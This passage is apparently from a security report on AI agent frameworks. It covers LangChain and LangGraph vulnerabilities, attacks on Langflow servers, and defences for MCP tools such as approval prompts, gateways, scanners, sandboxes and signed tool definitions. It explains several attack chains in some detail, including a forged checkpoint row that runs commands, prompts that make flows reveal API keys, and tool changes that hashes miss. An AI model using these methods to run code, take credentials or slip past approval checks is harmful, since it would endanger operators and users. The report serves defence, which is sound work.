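| CVE-2026-34070 | 7.5 | `langchain-core` | 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2026-44843 | 8.2 | `langchain-core` | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2026-45134 | 7.1 | `langsmith` (Python) | 0.8.0 |
| | | `langsmith` (JavaScript) | 0.6.0 |
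| | | `langchain` (Python) | 0.3.30 |

A team that updates `langchain-core` to 1.3.3 can still load a stranger's prompt without a warning if its version of `langsmith` is old. Updating only `langchain` can leave an older `langchain-core` in place, because pip normally keeps the installed version if the new `langchain` accepts it. LangGraph's checkpoint libraries have had their own flaws and need separate updates.

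The CVE records for the three `langchain-core` flaws add to the confusion because they name the affected product as "langchain" but list `langchain-core` version numbers. `langchain` has its own numbering and had reached 1.2.15 by April 2026. Someone running that version could read that CVE-2025-68664 affects versions below 1.2.5 and conclude that the application is safe without checking `langchain-core`.

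The advisory for the `load_prompt` flaw named only 1.2.22 as a fix, which was a further problem for teams on the older 0.3 series. A page on CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance, shows that LangChain later added the fix to that series too. A scanner that relies on the CVE record would still flag every 0.3 version as vulnerable.

### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow, IBM's visual tool for building agents, is separate from LangChain, though the two often appear in the same news reports. Users draw an agent as a diagram, called a flow, and Langflow runs it on a server. Attackers repeatedly broke into Langflow servers in 2026.

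One of the flaws they used, CVE-2026-33017, took a single web request and no login to exploit. Langflow let visitors run public flows, but a visitor could also send a replacement flow containing Python code, and the server ran it. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw exploit attempts within 20 hours of the 17 March advisory, before anyone had published attack code. The attackers took keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* advises users to install Langflow 1.9.0 or later.

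In June, Sysdig saw one attacker combine this flaw with CVE-2026-55255, which let anyone with an account run other users' flows. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), the attacker ran such flows with a prompt asking for their API keys. The second flaw added nothing on a company's own server, where the first already gave full control, but it could expose one customer's keys to another on a hosting service that keeps its customers' programs apart.

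Attackers also kept using old flaws. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers using CVE-2025-3248, which CISA had warned about in May 2025, to make Langflow servers help overload other websites. By late August 2026, CISA's list of exploited flaws included six in Langflow. *CVE-2026-33497* (CrowdSec, 2026) reports attempts from 275 internet addresses to exploit a seventh, which exposes the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. That number includes every address that sent matching requests, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Reports of attacks on Langflow continued in the autumn, including *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026).

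Nobody has confirmed comparable attacks through the LangChain flaws. CISA recorded that public demonstrations existed for CVE-2025-68664 and the `load_prompt` flaw, and that it knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-44843. It made each assessment within a day of the flaw appearing in the CVE database, so these assessments are weak evidence about the months since. None of the advisories or research reports on the three flaws describes a real victim.

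Langflow is much easier to attack than LangChain. Every Langflow server has the same URL paths, so an attacker can write one request and send it to thousands of machines. LangChain is a library inside other programs, so an attacker has to examine each application separately to find one that accepts the right kind of data, saves it and loads it again.

The same difference makes attacks on LangChain harder to detect. Sysdig could watch for requests to a known Langflow address, but an attack on a LangChain application might look like an ordinary chat message or tool result. Stealing a key would leave few traces in the application, and its owner might notice only when somebody used the key.

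## How LangGraph's stored state can run code

LangGraph saves an agent's progress so that a later run can continue from it, and uses its own decoder to turn the saved data back into Python objects. Unlike LangChain's loader, which can only create objects from a list of classes, this decoder could call almost any Python function named in the data, including one that runs operating system commands. Anyone who could alter the saved data, or get the application to load other data in its place, could therefore run programs on the agent's server.

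### Checkpoints and storage components

A LangGraph agent runs in steps that read and update a shared state, such as the conversation so far. A *checkpointer* saves that state to a database as a series of checkpoints. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint contains the state's values, the steps that should run next and details such as the step number. If the mail agent drafts an email in one step and sends it in another, a complete run leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's request, one with the draft and one with the final result. All the checkpoints of a conversation belong to one *thread*, which has its own identifier.

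LangGraph reads a checkpoint when the user writes again in the same thread, when someone approves a paused action, or when a developer replays an earlier run. An application can also request the latest state with `get_state()` or a thread's whole history with `get_state_history()`. All of these decode saved data. If an attacker alters that data on Saturday while the mail agent is waiting for someone to approve a draft, LangGraph decodes the altered data when the approval comes on Monday.

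By default, every checkpoint holds the full state, so LangGraph needs only the latest one to continue a conversation. A beta option saves only the changes and rebuilds the state from earlier checkpoints, so an altered old checkpoint could also affect an ongoing conversation.

A storage component connects LangGraph to a particular database. It must provide functions such as `put` to save a checkpoint, `get_tuple` to fetch one and `list` to search for several. LangChain publishes Python components for SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file, and for PostgreSQL, a database server. It recommends SQLite for experiments and local work, and PostgreSQL for production. Its JavaScript packages include components for MongoDB and for Redis, a fast data store that companies often use for temporary data. Developers can also write their own components.

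The component decides how to search the database, but it normally leaves decoding to `JsonPlusSerializer`, code that LangGraph's Python components share. A mistake in the decoder therefore affects nearly every type of database, unlike a search mistake, which affects only one.

### How decoding can run a command

LangGraph saves most data as msgpack, a compact binary format. Msgpack has only simple types, such as text, numbers and lists, so LangGraph uses msgpack extensions to store Python objects. The saved data for each object contains the name of a Python module, the name of something in that module, and a value. To rebuild the object, the decoder imports the module, looks up the second name and calls what it finds with the value.

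This works well for a date or an identifier. But Porat's *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), written for the security company Check Point, showed that the decoder did not check whether the name belonged to a harmless class. The data could name the standard Python function for running a system command, and the command would then run with the permissions of the agent's process.

Each saved checkpoint also has a label with its format, and the decoder relies on that label. An attacker who controls a database row can therefore pick any format the decoder still accepts, even one LangGraph no longer uses for saving. One of the formats is pickle, Python's own format for saved objects, which can call functions by design. LangGraph's checkpointers accept pickle only if a developer turns it on, for example to save tables from the data analysis library Pandas.

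Even with a safe decoder, an attacker who can alter a checkpoint can rewrite the conversation the agent resumes from, and the model would have no way to detect the change.

### Check Point's attack without write access

On 11 June 2026, Porat described a way to feed the decoder malicious data without changing anything in the database. The attack begins with a search of an agent's history. An application that lets users search old conversations may pass their choices to `get_state_history()` as a *filter*, a set of field names and the values to look for.

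The SQLite component turned this filter into a query in SQL, the database's language. It passed the values separately, so the database treated them only as data, but it copied the field names directly into the query text. A user who could choose a field name could therefore add their own SQL, which is called *SQL injection*. LangChain's advisory on the flaw (CVE-2025-67644), *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025), demonstrates a search that returns every checkpoint in the database, including other users' checkpoints.

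Porat also showed how an attacker could use the query to run a command. SQL allows a query to append a row of made-up values to its results, so the attacker adds one that looks like a checkpoint and contains malicious msgpack data. The component can't distinguish this row from the real ones and passes it to the decoder, which runs the command. The unsafe decoding is a separate flaw, CVE-2026-28277. The malicious row exists only in the query's results, so inspecting the stored checkpoints later won't reveal it.

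The attack requires a self-hosted application, an old version of the SQLite component, and a history search in which users can choose the field names. An application that lets users choose only the value to search for doesn't meet the last condition. Porat reports more than 50 million monthly downloads of LangGraph but doesn't estimate how many applications meet all the conditions. That number is probably far smaller than the download count, since LangChain recommends SQLite mainly for experiments.

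LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable. It uses PostgreSQL, according to Porat, and LangChain's advisory adds that customers can't replace its checkpointer. The PostgreSQL component used the same decoder but did not have this injection flaw. Porat did find lesser weaknesses in the component, which inserted numbers such as the result limit directly into a query. Python doesn't enforce declared types, so a careless application could pass text instead. LangChain fixed these weaknesses too.

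### The Redis flaw does less than some reports suggest

Check Point also reported CVE-2026-27022, an injection flaw in the Redis component. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that the chain works on self-hosted systems with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer". The published evidence supports this claim only for SQLite.

*RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), LangChain's advisory for the Redis flaw, describes how an attacker can add an "or" condition to a search and receive the checkpoints of all threads. That is a serious leak for a service with many customers, and the flaw is easier to exploit than the SQLite one because the attacker needs to control only a filter value. But the advisory doesn't mention code execution, and it concerns the JavaScript package, whereas the unsafe msgpack decoder is in the Python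 library. Porat describes the full attack only for SQLite and calls the Redis flaw a parallel issue.

Porat reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite component on 10 December in version 3.0.1, which was enough to break the chain. It fixed the Redis component in February 2026, in version 1.0.2 of `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis`. The Hacker News gives 1.0.1 as the first safe version, but the advisory and Porat give 1.0.2.

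The fix for the decoder came on 5 March. The advisory lists `langgraph` 1.0.10 as the fixed version, while Porat's timeline gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. Both packages matter because the decoder is in `langgraph-checkpoint`, and `langgraph` derives the list of types an agent needs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), however, states that no patch is publicly known.

### Three related flaws in the same decoder

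LangChain published the earliest of these flaws, CVE-2025-64439, on 5 November 2025, two weeks before Porat's report. At the time, LangGraph saved checkpoints as msgpack when it could, but switched to JSON if the state contained a certain kind of invalid text character. Its JSON decoder could call functions named in the data, much as the msgpack decoder did. Exploiting this flaw required neither write access nor a history search.

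An attacker therefore had to get both the invalid character and a dictionary in LangGraph's format for saved objects into the agent's state, though not necessarily at the same time. The GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent that receives the dictionary in the user's input and returns the character in a later step. LangGraph saves both and runs the command when it next loads the thread. A malicious remote MCP server could have supplied both if the agent kept the server's results as structured data.

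Version 3.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint` deprecated saving in JSON and allowed the JSON decoder to rebuild only approved classes. It still read JSON because users had old checkpoints in that format.

CVE-2026-27794 affects LangGraph's cache, which stores the result of a step so the agent doesn't have to repeat the step. The cache used the same decoder as the checkpointers, but with pickle turned on by default. According to LangChain's advisory (GitHub Advisory Database, *LangGraph*, 2026), an application was vulnerable only if its developers had set up a cache, turned on caching for at least one step, and left the cache where an attacker could write to it.

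In February 2026, LangChain turned pickle off by default in version 4.0.0. This change alone probably did little to stop an attacker who could write to the cache, because the attacker could have labelled the data as msgpack instead. The fix for the msgpack decoder came eight days after the advisory.

LangChain fixed the JSON decoder again in June, under CVE-2026-48775. GitLab's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) dates its entry 25 June and lists 4.1.1 as the fixed version. Before this fix, someone who could alter a stored checkpoint could still make the decoder rebuild objects that the application did not expect, which might run code. LangGraph now rebuilds a JSON object only by calling its class's ordinary constructor. The PyPA Advisory Database's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) describes a minor side effect in which some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries because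 their data no longer fits the current version of a class.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Fixed in | What the fix leaves to developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-64439 | Ordinary input that the agent saves | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 | Approving their own classes |
| CVE-2025-67644 | Field names in a history search | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 | Deciding which fields users may search |
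| CVE-2026-27022 | Field names or values in a history search | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 | The same |
| CVE-2026-27794 | Contents of the cache | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 | Keeping pickle off |
| CVE-2026-28277 | A stored checkpoint or a query's results | `langgraph` 1.0.10, `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 | Turning on strict mode |
| CVE-2026-48775 | A stored checkpoint | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 | Restricting who can write to the store |

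### A warning instead of a block

Strict mode is the most important entry in the last column. The March update gave LangGraph a list of safe types, such as dates and identifiers, and a way for developers to add their own. By default, though, the decoder still rebuilds types that aren't on the list and only logs a warning. To block them, a developer has to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to `true` or supply an explicit list. The SQLite fix stopped Check Point's attack. Going by the advisory's description, the March update would not have stopped it in its default setting.

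LangChain made this choice because many agents save objects of classes their developers wrote, and a strict default would have changed how those agents' old checkpoints load. Strict mode reduces this problem by inferring which classes the agent needs from its declared state, but it can miss some. In *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a post on LangChain's forum about an integration by the automation company UiPath, the missing classes belong to requests for human approval. Adding just those classes to the list turns on strict mode for everything else, so users' own objects load as plain dictionaries.

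According to the warning, LangGraph will block unregistered types in a future version. Some developers evidently treat it as a nuisance. In the forum thread *How to register type in langgraph*, a user named sog had tried to silence it by setting an environment variable that LangGraph doesn't read. Applications that haven't been attacked also produce the warning every time they load an unregistered class, so one triggered by an attacker's data would be one of many, and the attacker's command would probably have run by the time it appeared.

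LangChain still documents the permissive setting as the default. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.3.2 among the November 2026 releases but no change to that setting. An organisation that runs the newest version can therefore still be open to an attacker who can write to its store. LangChain's *jsonplus* warns that such an attacker may be able to run code.

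### Whether write access is already a disaster

LangChain calls the March and June decoder flaws "defense-in-depth" issues, meaning that the fix is a second barrier behind one that should already hold. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-28277, the GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), an attacker who can alter stored checkpoints has usually caused a serious incident already, but the decoder flaw lets them move from the database to the server and any cloud credentials there.

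That fairly describes a private database that only the agent can write to. But the advisory also said that an attack required altered data in the store, and that LangGraph's maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Check Point's made-up row requires no stored data. LangChain had blocked that attack three months earlier, so the advisory was wrong only about installations without the December update. Their developers could have read it as a reason to delay updating.

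In its December advisory, LangChain had also played down the injection flaw, arguing that users who can choose the field names in a search probably have legitimate access to the database already and so might gain nothing new. This is unconvincing for a website where customers search their own conversations, because those customers aren't allowed to read other people's conversations, let alone run commands on the server.

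GitHub's database gives the injection flaw a severity score of 7.3, based on a local attacker, although the advisory's example is a web address that accepts searches. The decoder flaw's score of 6.8 is based on an attacker with high privileges. Neither score covers an attack that combines the two flaws, which an ordinary user of a vulnerable website could carry out. A team that schedules updates by score might well have delayed fixing both.

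Sources disagree more openly about the severity of the cache flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, the vulnerability disclosure programme whose researchers found the flaw, states in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that an attack needs no authentication, and gives a score of 8.1. The rating in LangChain's advisory works out to 6.6. The two ratings differ only in the privileges the attacker needs, which are "none" in the first and "high" in the second. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in LangGraph* (2026) agrees with LangChain and calls the risk low.

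The 8.1 and 6.6 ratings can both be correct, because they describe different installations. LangGraph doesn't authenticate cache entries, so the risk depends on who can write to the database that holds them. A rating of 8.1 is appropriate if a Redis server is open to the network without a password, since anyone who can reach it can plant data, while 6.6 is closer if only a few administrators can write to it. The Zero Day Initiative's notice overstates how many applications were at risk because it omits that a developer has to turn caching on.

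The defence-in-depth argument doesn't apply to CVE-2025-64439, because the attacker only had to send data that the agent would save by itself. LangChain did not claim otherwise and told users to update immediately.

None of these sources reports a real attack. On 6 March, a day after CVE-2026-28277 was published, CISA recorded no exploitation of it. In June, LangChain knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-48775. But other researchers had independently found both parts of Check Point's chain by the end of 2025, and the June report explains the attack in detail.

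### Shared databases and other people's storage components

Whether an attacker could write to an agent's store depends largely on what else uses it. LangChain's cache advisory gives three examples of caches an attacker could write to: a Redis server with a weak password or none, a server shared with other customers or services, and a SQLite file in a folder where other accounts can write. The same conditions would expose checkpoints, as would leaked database credentials, including any obtained through CVE-2025-68664.

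Sharing a database meets the condition when the programs also share a login, as often happens when a team sets up a second agent by copying the first one's configuration. If an attacker then gets a malicious package into an unimportant test agent, that agent can write checkpoints that the production agent will decode. A reporting tool with read-only access can read conversations but can't plant a checkpoint. A service that can write only to its own tables can't plant one either.

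A local MCP server may be able to do the same, because a stdio server running under the agent's account can usually open the agent's SQLite file. The server can already run code, but an altered checkpoint would run code inside the agent's own process, with access to any environment variables the client withheld from the server.

LangGraph can optionally encrypt checkpoints, which prevents someone who copies the database from reading them. Encryption protects against a planted checkpoint only if the decoder also rejects data that wasn't encrypted with the right key.

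Third-party storage components add further risks, even when their authors are honest. In strict mode, LangGraph passes its list of permitted types only to components that support this. With other components, LangGraph may skip the check and write a warning. A component can also bypass the list by replacing the decoder's function for rebuilding objects with its own. A company that relies on strict mode therefore has to check the component as well as the setting.

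MongoDB's Python component fell behind LangGraph. MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* records that developers could not pass the component the list of approved JSON classes that LangGraph had introduced in version 3.0. MongoDB has since marked the task as done. Before version 3.0, the same limitation was an advantage because it also kept developers from turning on pickle.

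LangChain's own JavaScript component for MongoDB had a similar search flaw. An attacker could send a search condition, such as "any value greater than nothing", in place of a thread's identifier and receive other customers' checkpoints. The flaw exposed data but did not let attackers run code. Corgea's *LangGraph has NoSQL parameter injection in MongoDBSaver, allowing cross-tenant state access* lists 1.3.1 as the fixed version. Applications that created thread identifiers themselves, instead of accepting them from users, were generally safe.

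INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71433* (2026), an August entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a similar problem in how LangGraph's PostgreSQL and SQLite packages separated different users' stored items. Before version 3.1.1, the packages compared only the beginning of a name, so a search limited to `users.ann` could also return the items of `users.anna`. The attacker had to be logged in but didn't have to inject anything.

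LangChain's guide to writing custom components has sample code for saving a checkpoint and for fetching one by its identifier, but only a short description of `list`, the search function in which both of the injection flaws Check Point reported occurred. The sample code prevents injection by passing values to the database separately from the query, but the author of a new component has to know to do the same with the field names in a filter.

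## Limiting what a compromised component can do

Suppose the mail server from the first example has received a malicious update, and the host application has just started it. The code is now running under the developer's account, so checks on the package's name, publisher and signature come too late. The damage it does depends on which files and networks it can reach, what its keys allow, and whether anyone notices.

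### Approval prompts

A host can show the user each tool call with its inputs and wait for approval. The user can then stop a misled model from emailing a private file to a stranger. Approval has no effect on code that runs at installation, startup or launch, and a server can always do more than the user approved, as `postmark-mcp` did.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. The 32 include 16 of the 25 finished applications and, by subtraction, all 16 development kits. A developer who builds on one of these kits therefore has to add the approval step.

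A server can also send the user a question through the host, a feature MCP calls *elicitation*. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete data, have no server-side confirmation. Most servers that do request confirmation carry out the action anyway if the host can't show the question, or accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

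They then paired destructive tools with the 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs did not require anyone to approve the call. If every host supported elicitation, that share would fall only to 56.7%. If hosts instead asked for approval for every tool not labelled by its server as read-only or non-destructive, it would fall to 5.4%.

That last figure holds only if the labels are accurate. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and an attacker would label a dangerous tool as read-only. The change would prevent many accidents but offer little protection against a compromised server.

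The need for approval is growing because agents increasingly use tools that change things instead of only reading them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which tools that make changes rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

More permission prompts also make people less careful. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how tired users choose "Always Allow", which usually covers the whole tool. A user who lets a tool read source code this way also lets it read a password file. The paper proposes ConLeash, which sets bounds on each permission and asks the user again when a call goes outside them. This is a better use of the user's attention, as long as the user can understand the bounds.

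### Permitted servers and gateways

A company can restrict its agents to an approved list of MCP servers. If the host enforces the list, neither a developer nor a coding agent can add an unknown server, and a worm can't plant one by editing a configuration file. The list doesn't protect against an approved server that later becomes malicious.

The list should identify a server by its launch command or web address, because a server can report any name. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1, a rogue server copied the name and tool definition of an approved one. The copy was accepted when the approval was stored under the server's name, but not when it was stored under the launch command.

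A *gateway* is a program that carries messages between clients and servers and can block them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such programs, requires them to block a call if one of their own checks fails, and to record every decision. An unknown agent starts with no access to tools.

Since July, MCP requests over HTTP must include the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can allow or block a request without reading the rest of the message, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement. Checking only the headers is quick but coarse. The gateway can permit `send_email` and forbid `delete_mailbox`, but it can't check who will receive the email.

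A gateway also handles only MCP messages, so malicious code in a server or a LangChain package can bypass it by opening its own connection. A gateway that stores the keys for everything behind it, as LiteLLM's does, is itself an attractive target. If the gateway is set to block calls when it fails, a failure can stop every agent in the company.

### Scanners

An MCP scanner examines a server's tool list or source code for signs of malice or carelessness, usually before anyone connects to the server. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) explains why two scanners raise false alarms. Cisco's scanner uses a language model to assess tool descriptions, not code, so it flags legitimate tools with powerful functions. MCPSafetyScanner often treats the ability to read files or start processes as evidence of a compromise.

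A scanner that reads only the tool list can also miss malicious code behind an ordinary description. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on 1,907 sessions from a test with tampered servers and concluded that the scanner could not replace a trained detector. The comparison favours the trained detectors because some of them were trained on sessions from the same collection.

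More measurements exist for *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared three existing scanners against a simple word-based classifier, using skills from sources the classifier had not trained on.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
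| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |

At these rates, if 100 of the 10,000 skills in a directory were malicious, SkillFortify would flag about 25 of them and 4,940 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner would flag two or three of them and 109 harmless skills.

Scanners rarely flag the same items, so using several together doesn't solve the problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a public directory of about 67,000 skills. Of these, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 were flagged by all three. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills.

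The exact rates may differ for MCP servers, but a company that automatically blocks whatever a scanner flags will probably lose many useful components and still let malicious ones through. Scanners are more useful to specialists who investigate the alerts, as Koi did with `postmark-mcp`.

### Sandboxes

A *sandbox*, often a container, is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients start local servers in a sandbox with minimal permissions and let users grant more, such as access to one folder. The mail server would get only its key and a connection to the mail provider, so even after a malicious update it couldn't read the developer's source code or SSH keys, or alter the agent's checkpoints.

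Running a server in a sandbox is safer than only withholding environment variables from it. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* describes two malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework from 17 November that read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes. A server without a sandbox could read the variables of the agent that started it in the same way, whereas a container normally hides other processes.

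A sandbox can't protect what the component needs for its work, such as the mail that `postmark-mcp` copied. A LangChain or LangGraph package shares the agent's process, so the sandbox has to enclose the whole agent, including its model keys.

The main drawback of sandboxing is having to work out what each server needs. If the limits are too tight, the server fails, and the developer may then give the container access to the whole home folder, which removes most of the protection. Sandbox software also has its own flaws and needs updates.

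### Limits on outbound connections

An attacker cannot use stolen data until it leaves the machine. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that companies should block outbound connections to any destination not on an approved list.

Allowing outbound connections only to approved destinations would have stopped some of the thefts. The Microsoft Agent Framework malware sent everything in a single request to webhook.site, and the malware in LiteLLM's March releases used a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. Few production servers need to contact either. But `@langgraphjs/toolkit` sent its data to a server on Google Cloud, so a rule that allows all of Google Cloud would have let it through. ChainDrop spread through GitHub, which most development teams can't block.

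Such a list is therefore practical for a production agent that uses a model provider, a database and a few other services. It is less practical for a developer's laptop, and almost unworkable for an agent that has to browse the web.

Companies also need to restrict connections to their internal systems. When a client logs in to a remote MCP server, it fetches several web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply an internal address, such as the one from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, and some of the response may leak back to the attacker through error messages. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends sending these requests through an *egress proxy*, a program that checks outgoing connections and refuses internal destinations. Checking the domain name in advance isn't enough, because the attacker can point the domain at a harmless address for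 the check and at an internal one for the request.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the client package `mcp-remote` that let a malicious remote server run commands on the user's machine by supplying a crafted login address. MCP's guidance now forbids clients to open login addresses through a command shell.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A stolen key that can only send mail from one address is less useful to an attacker than one that can also read the mailbox. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients start with permission for low-risk reading and request more when the user first needs it. By contrast, LiteLLM gave an experimental agent platform an unrestricted token for its whole GitHub organisation. The guidance also forbids servers to accept tokens issued for a different service, partly because an attacker with a stolen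 token could otherwise use the server to hide who is making the requests.

Paulsen recommends credentials that expire within an hour. Attackers were testing stolen AWS keys within about four and a half hours of LiteLLM's October release. A one-hour credential stolen at the start would have expired by then.

This works only if the malicious code has stopped, because code that is still running can request new tokens. The Microsoft Agent Framework malware tried to get tokens from Azure and build systems, although the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that it received any.

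Paulsen advises companies to delete each build environment after its job finishes. This stops any malicious code running there and removes anything it installed, but it doesn't recover data the code has already sent out.

### Mirrors and waiting periods

An *internal mirror* is a company's own package store, which its installers use instead of npm or PyPI. If it holds only approved versions, a developer or agent requesting a misspelled or invented package name gets an error. The company also has to block direct access to the public registries, or a package runner can bypass the mirror. Approving packages takes staff time, and a mirror doesn't cover remote MCP servers or the programs a package downloads while it runs.

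A *waiting period* is a rule that accepts a new version only after it has been public for a set time. The table shows how three waiting periods would have worked against malicious releases whose time online is known. Thoughtworks reports that malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours and may have affected up to 5,000 users.

| Malicious release | Time available | One-hour wait | One-day wait | One-week wait |
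| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 40 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes | Too short | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images | 2 hours 34 minutes | Too short | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Too short | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | About 8 days | Too short | Too short | Too short |

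Waiting one day would have been enough for every release except `postmark-mcp`, the only one that did not belong to a well-known product. Researchers probably find malicious code sooner in widely used software, so a company may want to wait longer for obscure packages.

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. Attackers began to exploit a Langflow flaw within 20 hours of the advisory, so waiting even one day to install the fix would have been too long. Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for urgent patches, but only after someone has verified them. Without that check, an attacker could label a malicious release a security fix to avoid the wait.

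### Signed tool definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which providers sign each tool's definition, including its description, inputs, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the permissions and stores a hash of the definition. If the definition changes, the client asks again, even if the version number is the same. This would prevent an attacker without the provider's key from imitating a signed tool or secretly rewriting its description.

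An ETDI signature covers a tool's definition but not the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version but later starts uploading financial documents. ETDI would not necessarily catch this, because even if it includes a hash of the server's interface description, new code can steal files without changing the interface. A dishonest provider, or an attacker who controls the provider's build pipeline, could also sign a malicious definition.

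ETDI would also require publishers to manage signing keys, and users would face more approval requests. The paper describes a prototype but reports no measurements of its overhead or effectiveness.

A client can detect changes to a tool's definition without signatures by storing its own hash of it, but which changes it catches depends on which parts of the definition it hashes. jkelly-dev1 tested eight malicious changes under the current version of MCP. Hashing only the name and description, the fields an approval prompt typically shows, caught one or two of them, while hashing the entire definition caught seven.

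One change the narrower hash missed uses a setting introduced in July that copies a tool's input into a web request header, where programs that relay the request can read it. If the input is a password, the attacker can collect it without changing anything the user or model sees. No hash caught the eighth change, because the tool's definition linked to an external file describing the inputs, and the attacker changed only that file. The project's author chose the eight changes, so the seven-out-of-eight result doesn't measure how often hashes would detect real attacks.

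The server can also influence how soon the client notices a change, because it sets how long the client may reuse the tool list. The development kit used in the tests accepts reuse times of up to 24 hours. In a simulation with a reuse time of five minutes, nine of 12 tool calls took place after the change but before the client noticed it. When the client limited reuse to one minute, this fell to one call.

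MCP has adopted none of these checks. The current specification doesn't require a client to ask for approval again when a tool changes, and no title in its list of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026, concerns signing or pinning tool definitions. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that SEP-1766, a proposal for servers to publish a hash of each tool, was still open on 1 May. MCP Hangar, which makes software for managing MCP servers, had already begun to implement it. Its design requires an administrator to approve each new hash, because automatically trusting the first one could mean trusting a server that was malicious from the start.

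### Which party can stop which attack

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) assigns 49 attacks to six layers of an MCP system. For each attack, the paper identifies the first layer that could prevent it and a second that could limit the damage. When a tool turns malicious after approval, the first layer is the registry. The second is the host, which can monitor the tool as it runs, whereas the registry has only the information submitted to it.

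They then judged which attacks each of 13 defences made for MCP should be able to handle. The last column of the table gives the median share covered, so at least half of the defences cover no more than that.

| Layer | Who controls it | Best coverage | Median coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Model provider | 44% | 11% |
| Host | Maker of the AI application | 38% | 8% |
| Client | Maker of the MCP library | 36% | 9% |
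| Server | Author or operator of the server | 50% | 33% |
| Transport | Whoever runs the connection | 50% | 0% |
| Registry and supply chain | Directories and package stores | 100% | 17% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the host, the transport and the supply chain are poorly defended. Their figures clearly support this for the host and the transport, but less clearly for the supply chain. In the figures, ToolHive covers all of the supply-chain attacks and MCP-Scan covers 83%, though most of the other defences cover one in six or none. They also write that only MCP-Gateway protects the transport at all, but their figures show 25% coverage for two other defences.

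For initial access, the individual results matter more than these averages. None of the 13 covers the delivery of a malicious program file, and only one covers remote code execution.

The percentages reflect what each defence is designed to stop, not what it stopped in tests, so a scanner can get full credit for an attack it usually misses. The study also covers only defences built for MCP. Ordinary sandboxes, limits on outbound traffic and package mirrors fill part of the gap, and the host's maker or the company that runs it can add them without waiting for changes to MCP.

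### What official guidance requires

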